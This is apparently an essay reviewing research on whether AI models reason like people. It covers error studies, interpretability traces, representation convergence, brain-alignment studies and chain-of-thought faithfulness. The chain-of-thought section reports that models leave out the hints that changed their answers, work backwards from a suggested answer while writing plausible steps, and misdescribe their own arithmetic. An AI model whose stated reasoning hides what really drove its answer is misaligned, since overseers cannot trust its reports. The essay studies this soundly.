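| Format of the experiment | Best model | People against people |
|---|---|---|
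| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Models have become more human-like on this measure as they have grown, but much more slowly than they have improved at mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least closely on physical reasoning, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

Some of the gap comes from comparing people within a single experiment. Repeating the experiments with new people gives a fairer comparison, but a clear gap remains. When the team did this for 15 of the experiments, with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

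Wu and colleagues argue that better reasoning does not explain why the models differ from people. Their evidence is thin, because only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy scores. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini also tended to match people more closely on the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. If better reasoning caused the differences, we would expect a weaker match on those experiments.

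A model also gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question, while answers from a group of people vary more. Wu and colleagues had to ask the models to describe the likely spread of answers to compare it with the human spread. In this respect, a model is more like one person with settled opinions than like the population whose writing it learned from.

### Likely words and unfamiliar rules

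In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues used the way models are pretrained to predict where they would fail. A system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One of their tests used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. "Meet me at noon" becomes "Zrrg zr ng abba", and "Meet me at moon" becomes "Zrrg zr ng zbba". Both messages take the same steps to decode, but a system that relies on what people usually write may answer "noon" both times.

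GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which scored 92% and 47%. Reasoning greatly improved both scores but did not close the gap between them. People with a pencil and a table of letters would probably do about equally well on both kinds of message, though people also sometimes read what they expect instead of what is there, which is why proofreaders miss errors.

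Another way to separate a general skill from a familiar routine is to change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to add in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 15 + 14 makes 30. The models did better than guessing but much worse than in ordinary arithmetic. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a similar test by Lewis and Mitchell, using letter puzzles. Asked what ijkl becomes if abcd becomes abce, people and models both answer ijkm. Lewis and Mitchell then altered the alphabet. If b and u swap places, for example, the letter after t is b, so qrst should become qrsb. People handled such puzzles about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did much worse.

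Webb, Holyoak and Lu, whose earlier claims about GPT-3 had prompted these tests, replied in 2024 that the altered puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did poorly. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it did about as well as people. This suggests that GPT-4 could work out the pattern but made mistakes in applying it. Today's agents routinely write and run code, so the original failure is better evidence of how a 2023 model worked without tools than of what a current system can do.

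### Long puzzles

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues timed people on seven kinds of problem and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote on the same problems. The models wrote more on problems that took people longer. Arithmetic took people little time and models few tokens, while abstract visual puzzles took much more of both. The pattern also held among problems of the same kind.

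The match with people's timing supports the human-like view, because the models were never trained to produce it. But some problems have more steps than others, so the same problems can take more work under two quite different methods. A calculator, for example, also does more work for a long division than for a short sum.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that the pattern did not hold on very long puzzles. They gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make steadily larger, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well on small towers but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the towers approached that size, the models began to write less, even though they had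 room for more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that a full list of moves for the larger towers would exceed the models' output limits. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, and the models had lost marks for failing to solve them. A Spanish team then reran both puzzles. The models solved very large river crossings when given only solvable ones, but they still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, which take 255 moves and should fit within the limits. Lawsen's objections therefore explain part of the failure.

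Much of the rest may come from small errors adding up, as they do on all-or-nothing exams. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will finish a ten-disc tower, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each move to several fresh copies of a small model and taking a vote. Since extra copies removed the failure, it was a difference of degree. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, and few people could write out even 1,023 moves without a mistake.

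### Uneven ability in late 2026

In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier came out in July 2025. The same model completed only about 21% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published that figure in November 2026, along with a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

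These two scores can't be compared on a single scale of human ability. The freelance projects come from many professions, including architecture, animation and game development, and no single freelancer could do most of them well. An agent that completes 41% may already have a wider range than any one person. Performance is uneven relative to how hard each task is for people in that field. Every project on the index was ordinary work for some professional, while the mathematics problems are hard even for specialists.

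Models' weaknesses also change quickly. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet designed in 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. In late 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder edition of ARC in March 2025, on which the people it tested averaged 60%. The best models scored a few per cent at first, but in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

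A third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, and compares how efficiently people and machines learn to play them. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Scores on the second version rose quickly, so the launch figure is weak evidence about December's models.

People's abilities are uneven too, but people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can learn something general from a single exam. A model's score on a test designed for people is a much weaker guide to its other abilities. Wu and colleagues suggest that this unevenness comes from training, since mathematics and coding are so well suited to reinforcement learning. If so, it partly reflects where companies have been able to train their models, and it could shrink without the models' methods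 becoming any more human-like.

### Testing machines as one tests animals and infants

Mitchell argues that we can't learn much about a machine's abilities from its test score alone. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study animals and babies. These psychologists can't assume that a correct response means what it would mean in an adult, so they look for other explanations and design experiments to rule them out.

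The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Liu and Ding used the same kind of control when they deleted Centaur's instructions to see whether it still performed well.

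Mitchell's other example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The original team disputed this, and in 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of long argument between rival teams is common in psychology and rare in AI.

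Her own group applied the approach to a simpler set of ARC puzzles. They asked o3, Claude and Gemini to draw the resulting grid and state the rule they had found. When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini's rule used the numbers that stood for the colours. The rule fitted the examples, but people would never have thought of it because they saw only colours.

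That difference in format weakens the comparison, because people given the same grids as lists of digits might also have found rules about digits. When Mitchell's group gave the models pictures instead, the models' scores fell sharply, but in some cases they stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Psychologists distinguish between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is managing to show it. Test scores measure performance, so they can understate or overstate competence.

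Mitchell said in March 2026 that language models do not yet have the kind of internal models of the world that people use to deal with novelty (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She takes no side on whether intelligence needs a body. She thinks individual people are less general than they seem, and that much of human generality comes from living among others. In August, Quanta Magazine reported her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" whose mechanisms are not human.

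Mitchell complains that colleagues dismiss negative findings because models improve so fast. Her colleagues have a point about particular failures, since the best models have largely lost the belief bias that older ones had, and AI proofs of open problems are hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle novelty. Her recommendations on method have held up better, because a control experiment can expose a misleading success in a new model as easily as in an old one.

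### What a shared error shows

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the belief bias they found. The models may have copied it from people, who write down bad arguments for conclusions they like. Or people and models may have developed it independently. Most conclusions people meet in daily life are believable and true, so trusting the believable ones usually works. Most text is believable too, so a model that expects believable conclusions will predict text better.

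The cipher results fit the second explanation well. Choosing "noon" over "moon" is much like choosing "cars have engines" over "mice are insects". In both cases the model favours what people would normally write over what the rule requires. A single tendency could therefore produce both the syllogism error, which researchers count as human-like, and the cipher error, which they count as alien. People show this tendency strongly when they judge arguments but probably much less when they decode letters one at a time, so they may make the syllogism error for a different reason than models do.

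Some human errors come from the limits of the body. People forget the eighth digit because they can hold only a few in mind at once, and a machine would not pick up that limit by reading, however much it read. Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, including some from memory experiments. It learned to predict people's choices without acquiring the memory limit that shapes them, and could still repeat 256 digits.

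An error that models share with people is therefore weak evidence that they reason the same way, unless we can rule out both imitation and the difficulty of the problem as causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing what a model reads during training and seeing whether its bias toward believable conclusions changes too. If a model that had never read a bad argument still showed this bias, it could not have copied it from people's mistakes.

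## Whether the methods inside the models resemble human thought

Researchers can also look for a model's method directly, instead of inferring it from errors. Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number the network computes, change some of them and run the network again. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a living brain. The comparison with human thought here is at Marr's algorithmic level, the steps a system takes from a problem to an answer.

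### Tracing an answer

A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so watching neurons one at a time reveals little. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once.
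2. They label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. One may respond to Texas, another to requests for a capital city.
3. For a given prompt, they trace which features strengthen which others, all the way to the output.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This counts against the simplest version of the pattern view, because a system that had only memorised the sentence would have had no middle step to replace. But the trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin,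 so the model was using a memorised association alongside the two-step reasoning.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The method also leaves out how the network selects which earlier words to draw on. Their examples show that a model can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

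### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

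People also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15. But a child at school then carries the one into the next column, as most pocket calculators do, and the trace of Claude's addition contains no such step.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998 instead. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic it could use in different contexts, not just a memorised list of sums.

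The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People usually explain addition this way in writing, but it is not what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations, while it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

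This is weaker evidence of an alien method than people often take it to be, because it compares what the model does inside with what schools teach people to do on paper. Nobody has traced a sum through a human brain in the same detail. People may also have a rough route and an exact one. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who accepted that 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He had apparently lost exact arithmetic but kept his sense of size. Nobody knows whether a healthy brain combines two such routes as Claude does.

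### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same study found that the model represented possible rhymes before starting a line of verse, which looks much more human. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the first word of the new line. They also influenced words along the way, such as the "like" that set up the comparison with a rabbit. A system that produces one token at a time might instead have improvised until it reached the end of the line and then looked for a rhyme.

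When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. A line about a tall stack of books became one about shelves "vibrant and green". The team found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because the model does not always plan ahead.

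Nobody trained the model to plan. Pretraining rewards only good predictions of the next token, but working out how a rhyming line will end makes the middle of the line easier to predict. Many poets also pick a rhyme first and write towards it.

The model looks more human when it writes verse than when it adds, but its method for verse is described more loosely. "Choose an ending, then write towards it" fits many mechanisms, while the account of addition goes almost digit by digit. An equally detailed account of the rhyming would probably look less human too, and a loose description of the addition ("estimate the answer, then get the last digit right") would fit how many people do sums in their heads.

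### Whether different systems form the same map

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers. The list is like a position on a map, where things the network represents as similar lie close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these maps become more alike as networks improve, even when one network has seen only pictures and another only text. The paper argues that this happens because pictures and text record the same world, and because few maps are good enough for many different tasks. If the hypothesis is right, a very capable machine might share much of our map of the world, whatever its origin.

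Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures on a vision model's map and the ten captions nearest to its caption on a language model's map. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Scores were higher for better language models but reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

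Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can look alike by accident, because they have longer lists of numbers and more layers from which to pick the best match. They measured this effect by shuffling the pairs. After they corrected for it, the correlation between a language model's ability and the overall similarity of the maps fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. The correlation with shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. So the maps of better models are more alike in which things are close together, but not clearly alike in how far apart things are.

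Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used a much larger collection. One pair of models scored 0.135 when the neighbours came from 1,024 items and 0.008 when they came from 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, and both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

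Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that drop. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), it comes at least partly from the measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a crowded collection. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses a tree that links all the items and finds agreement beyond close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* counters that this result mostly repeats agreement about each item's single nearest neighbour. None of these studies undermines the finding about broad categories.

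Most of this evidence compares machines with other machines, but colour allows a direct comparison with people. The distances between colour words in language models are much like the distances people perceive between the colours, and Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement from which colours appear near each other in photographs. A model can therefore learn from text that crimson is close to scarlet, which people learn by looking. But Huh and colleagues also give a more mundane explanation for convergence, which is that researchers often set out to build systems that imitate people. Even when models and people represent colours similarly, they may use different methods to reason about them.

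### Predicting brain activity

Another line of research compares models with brains. Neuroscientists record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, and give the story's text to a language model. Using part of the story, they fit a formula that predicts the activity of each brain region from the model's internal numbers, then test it on a part they held back. Many teams have found that these formulas predict brain activity well above chance. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models give better predictions. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order in which the brain processes a word.

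A model's features can predict brain activity even if the model and the brain compute differently. Deep Blue's scores for each position might have predicted Kasparov's pulse even if Kasparov calculated nothing like them. Similarly, a brain and a model that receive the same story will both respond to its content, which could explain why one predicts the other. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) adds that one layer may contain thousands of features, from grammar to meaning, and any mixture of them could be responsible for the prediction. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether the model's features predict brain activity from the question of whether the brain uses the same algorithms, and says that this kind of study answers only the first.

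*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection with brain recordings from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. It made little difference which model layer was used for the predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers match stages of processing in the brain. Models that take context into account also did not consistently beat simple word vectors, which represent "bank" the same way whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep money. Much of the predictive success may therefore come from the meanings of single words. Most of the models were versions of BERT, which is small and old, so newer models might do better.

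Some researchers had also treated brain activity that precedes a word as a sign that the brain, like a language model, predicts the next word. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* shows that regularities in the speech itself can produce the same result.

A stricter test keeps the words the same and changes who does what to whom. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. In one sentence a cameraman brought equipment to a director, and in another the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. The researchers tested whether the sentences that each model represented similarly also produced similar brain activity. For sentences that shared most of their words, the correlation was −0.20 for a method that ignores word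 order, −0.05 for language models, and 0.07 for a method that records each word's role separately.

This is good evidence that the language models' single summary of a sentence gives too little weight to roles, but weaker evidence that the models can't represent roles, because the winning method used GPT-4 to label them. People's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had about zero correlation with brain activity, so a low score on this test doesn't rule out understanding a sentence as people do.

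*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) is harsher still. Jia reanalysed existing recordings with controls such as random numbers and model features shifted to the wrong moment in the story. In all 146 combined comparisons, the controls explained the apparent match. But the test is very demanding. In one of the three main data sets, even the comparison of one person's brain with another's did not pass the relevant part.

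### Language apart from thought

The brain research most relevant to the pattern view concerns language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is using language to get something done in the world. The two rely on different brain mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023) gives that paper's example of people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows brain damage. Some have lost much of their grammar but can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and work out what other people are thinking.

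Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of thought, in a person or a machine. In 2023 Mahowald and colleagues judged models to be surprisingly good at the formal part of language, such as grammar, and patchy at the functional part, which includes using language to reason. They expected that human-like use of language might require separate mechanisms for the two. Their assessment of models' abilities is out of date, since models now prove theorems and write large programs. Developers achieved this mainly through more training and better use of written reasoning. They did not build in a separate language system, though training may have produced some separation.

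Language and thought may also be less separate in the brain than the aphasia cases suggest. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult don't show that language and thought developed separately. A person who loses language at fifty has already used it for decades to learn how to think about logic puzzles. Language models depend on language even more, because they learned nearly everything from text and their chains of thought consist of it.

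### What the chain of thought leaves out

Chains of thought would be the simplest evidence of a model's methods if they were accurate. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their accuracy by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, the chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

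Models also leave things out of their stated reasoning when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were not fully accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, also cites work in which models left key factors out of their reasoning, with large differences between model families.

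Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation in a case where it worked backwards from a suggested answer. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the trace showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. The written steps looked fine because 0.8 is the correct cosine to one decimal place, if the angle is in radians. But when the team changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 regardless of the hint.

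A chain of thought is more than a report, however, because the model uses the text it has written to produce the rest. Researchers can test how much the model depends on that text by cutting the chain short or inserting a mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which models often reached the correct answer anyway, which suggests they had not needed the written steps. Those experiments used ordinary models and fairly easy questions. When a problem is too long for the network to solve in one pass, the answer has to depend on something in the text, even if the text leaves out other influences.

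### People's accounts of themselves

People also give false reasons for what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked, almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an observer would.

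Claude did something similar with 36 + 59. It gave a plausible account of how a person would add the numbers, but the process that produced this account was separate from the one that had added them. The false report is therefore, if anything, a similarity between models and people, not a sign that they differ in kind. One difference is that the shoppers were describing human choices, while Claude described a human method to explain a calculation it had done another way.

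A chain of thought is better compared with what people say while working on a problem than with their explanations afterwards, which psychologists have long trusted less. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved 30 problems, and compared them with 450 chains of thought from 15 models. GPT-4.1 marked each one for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, breaking a problem into parts or working backwards from the goal.

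Every element that people used also appeared in the models' reasoning, and much the same elements went with correct answers in both. The differences were in how people and models kept track of their own thinking:

- People more often considered their circumstances and the limits of their own knowledge. Models more often went step by step in a fixed order.
- When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning usually became less coherent, and some said that they were bad at this sort of problem. The models' wrong answers came with reasoning almost as coherent as their right ones.
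- On open-ended problems, people paid more attention to their goals and limits than on well-defined ones. Models paid less, and also did less checking.

Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work less when an answer can't be verified because they learned to check on tasks with verifiable answers. They also gave models a plan based on successful reasoning, and the strongest group improved by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, so those models had abilities they did not use unprompted.

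The study compares words, so it can overstate the likeness. A model that learned from human writing will produce phrases such as "let me check that" whether or not it then checks anything. The study can also overstate some differences, since people thinking aloud skip steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them.

### What is shared and what is unknown

The best evidence for a shared method comes from experiments that changed something inside a model. They showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as a middle step and chose a rhyme before writing the line, and people can do both. The evidence for shared broad categories is also fairly good, although it comes mostly from comparing machines with one another. Models' ability to predict brain activity is weaker evidence, since knowledge of word meanings could account for much of it.

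Some differences are also well supported. The model does not add numbers the way schools teach people to, and the models that Li and colleagues studied monitored themselves less on open-ended problems, while people monitored themselves more. More copies or faster chips alone would not change either behavior, but different training might. These are differences in method, and they don't establish whether people can solve any problem that models can't.

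Researchers don't yet know whether most of the methods inside AI models resemble human thought. They have traced a few dozen short tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, while today's systems reason for hours. Scientists understand human methods even less. They know more about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 than about how any person does it, because brain scanners show which regions are active during a sum or a sentence but not the steps, and people's own accounts are unreliable.

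## What learning from human text does and does not make human

Nobody has traced most of the methods inside today's models, but a good deal is known about how the models came to exist. Some researchers therefore argue from origin. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, gives the fullest version, which comes down to four steps:

1. The pressures that form a mind determine what kind of mind it is.
2. Animal minds, including ours, formed under pressure to keep a body alive among predators, rivals and allies.
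3. Language models formed under pressure to imitate human text, earn rewards on set tasks and please users.
4. Language models are therefore a different kind of mind from any animal's.

Karpathy uses the argument to explain how models behave. He says imitation lets them write like anyone in the training text, task rewards teach them to guess what a test requires, and competition for users' approval leads them to flatter people. Evolution selects against gaps in ability because an animal that fails at one important task may die, but a model can miscount the letters in a word without any such consequence.

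### From a different origin to a different kind

The second and third steps are fair descriptions, but the first is too strong. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately but are much alike, because optics allows few good ways to form a sharp image. They still differ in some details, such as the octopus having no blind spot because its nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells. Flies see with hundreds of tiny lenses instead. Powered flight evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, each time with flapping wings. Separate origins can therefore lead to the same method, the same method with different details, or a different method.

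Language models also have a reason to resemble us that octopuses never had. The octopus eye evolved to see, whether or not it matched ours, but pretraining rewards a network for reproducing what people write. Training will push the network towards representing grief roughly as people do if that is the easiest way to predict a widow's letters. If another way is easier, training will push the network towards that instead, as apparently happened with Claude's two-route addition.

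Karpathy calls models humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, but a muddled one, because they are made of human material. In a passage quoted in Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he suggests that models, which he calls "ghosts", may be to animals what planes are to birds. His argument is strongest for motives, since predicting text doesn't require a model to get hungry or dread death, though it can write like someone who does. The argument is weaker for reasoning, because people have written down so many of the steps they use to reason.

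### A library or a mind

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, deny that large models are minds of any kind. They group them with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up the knowledge of millions of buyers and sellers without understanding any of it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the article, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes between minds, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval (post signed CRS, 2025).

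Farrell and colleagues contrast this with intelligent agents such as people and other animals, which perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of that world, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images". They accept that an artificial system could one day do what these agents do, since brains do, but think that scaling up current designs won't produce such a system. *AI as Social Technology* builds on their article and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

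Agents are the obvious objection to comparing AI systems to libraries. The system that spent a week on genomics for Anthropic assembled data, trained a model on them and measured the result, which is closer to revising a theory than to looking one up. AI systems have also proved theorems that were in no library. Farrell and colleagues could answer that people still choose nearly all the goals, and that the agent could do little without the scientific literature. Both points are true, but scientists also depend on that literature.

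The view that AI models are a cultural technology explains well where their knowledge comes from. It described what the chatbots of 2023 could do with that knowledge much better than it describes what the agents of 2026 can do. Calling a model a cultural technology doesn't settle whether it also reasons.

### Knowledge nobody can put into words

Some of what people know may never have been written down. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues this in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, which the publisher summarises in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge, which people have but can't state: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. For example, a virtuoso violinist can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. Denning argues that computers can never receive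 such knowledge because they need everything encoded in symbols.

His main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries and still lacked the background knowledge that makes someone an expert.

Cyc shows that common sense is very hard to write out as a list of statements, but data may still contain it. A recording of a violinist contains information about bowing that the violinist could never put into words, and a network can learn from the recording without anyone stating a rule. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus overlooked this possibility. According to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus held that computers could never drive cars because nobody could spell out the skill as the explicit instructions a computer needs. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in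 several American cities, and much of their skill comes from recorded and simulated driving.

Language models likewise learned much common sense from text that mostly takes it for granted. Denning himself says that neural networks develop a machine tacit knowledge that people can't read. If so, a computer already stores know-how that nobody can state as numbers in its memory, and his representation problem was supposed to rule that out.

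He is right that nobody has recorded most of what hands do and that robots are still clumsy. He also says that a robot can't grasp how a musician feels. No amount of good playing would refute that, because the claim is about experience, not skill.

### Words heard and tokens read

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits teams to 100 million words of training data, because its organisers estimate that a child hears fewer than that by age 13. K2-Horizon was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit.

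The gap between how many words language models and children need to learn a language is smaller than it looks. On the language tests in the first round of the BabyLM competition, the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Learning a language evidently doesn't require that much text, and much of the extra text covers subjects no 13-year-old knows, such as tax law and organic chemistry.

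Children also learn from more than words. By Moravec's figures, each eye sends the brain about ten million signals about edges and movement every second. Over a four-year-old's 16,000 or so waking hours, that comes to nearly 600 trillion signals per eye, almost 40 times the number of tokens K2-Horizon was trained on. But most of these signals are repetitive, and blind children learn to talk too, so eyesight can't be the main explanation.

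Evolution may also give children a head start. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", which would make it unfair to compare pretraining with childhood alone. But Moravec points out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up about 6 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each, around a thousand times as much. Children therefore can't inherit anything like a trained network. They must inherit a very good way of learning, along with some instincts, and nobody knows how that way of learning works.

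This is probably a real difference in how people and AI systems learn. Where text is plentiful, training on more of it closes the gap in results. In a new field with only a dozen known examples, there is no more data to add, so people's way of learning may matter more.

### Learning on the job, and copying what was learned

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can learn from the text of a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. To carry information over, developers have the software save notes and add them to later conversations.

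Some people depend on notes for the same reason. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still reason and hold a conversation, and nobody thought his mind had become non-human. Fixed weights are therefore a handicap more than a sign of alien thought. It is unclear how serious the handicap is. In an October 2025 interview quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons agents couldn't replace an employee, and guessed that fixing these problems would take about a decade. Agents became useful for long stretches of skilled work much sooner than that, which suggests that notes and longer inputs can compensate for much of the handicap.

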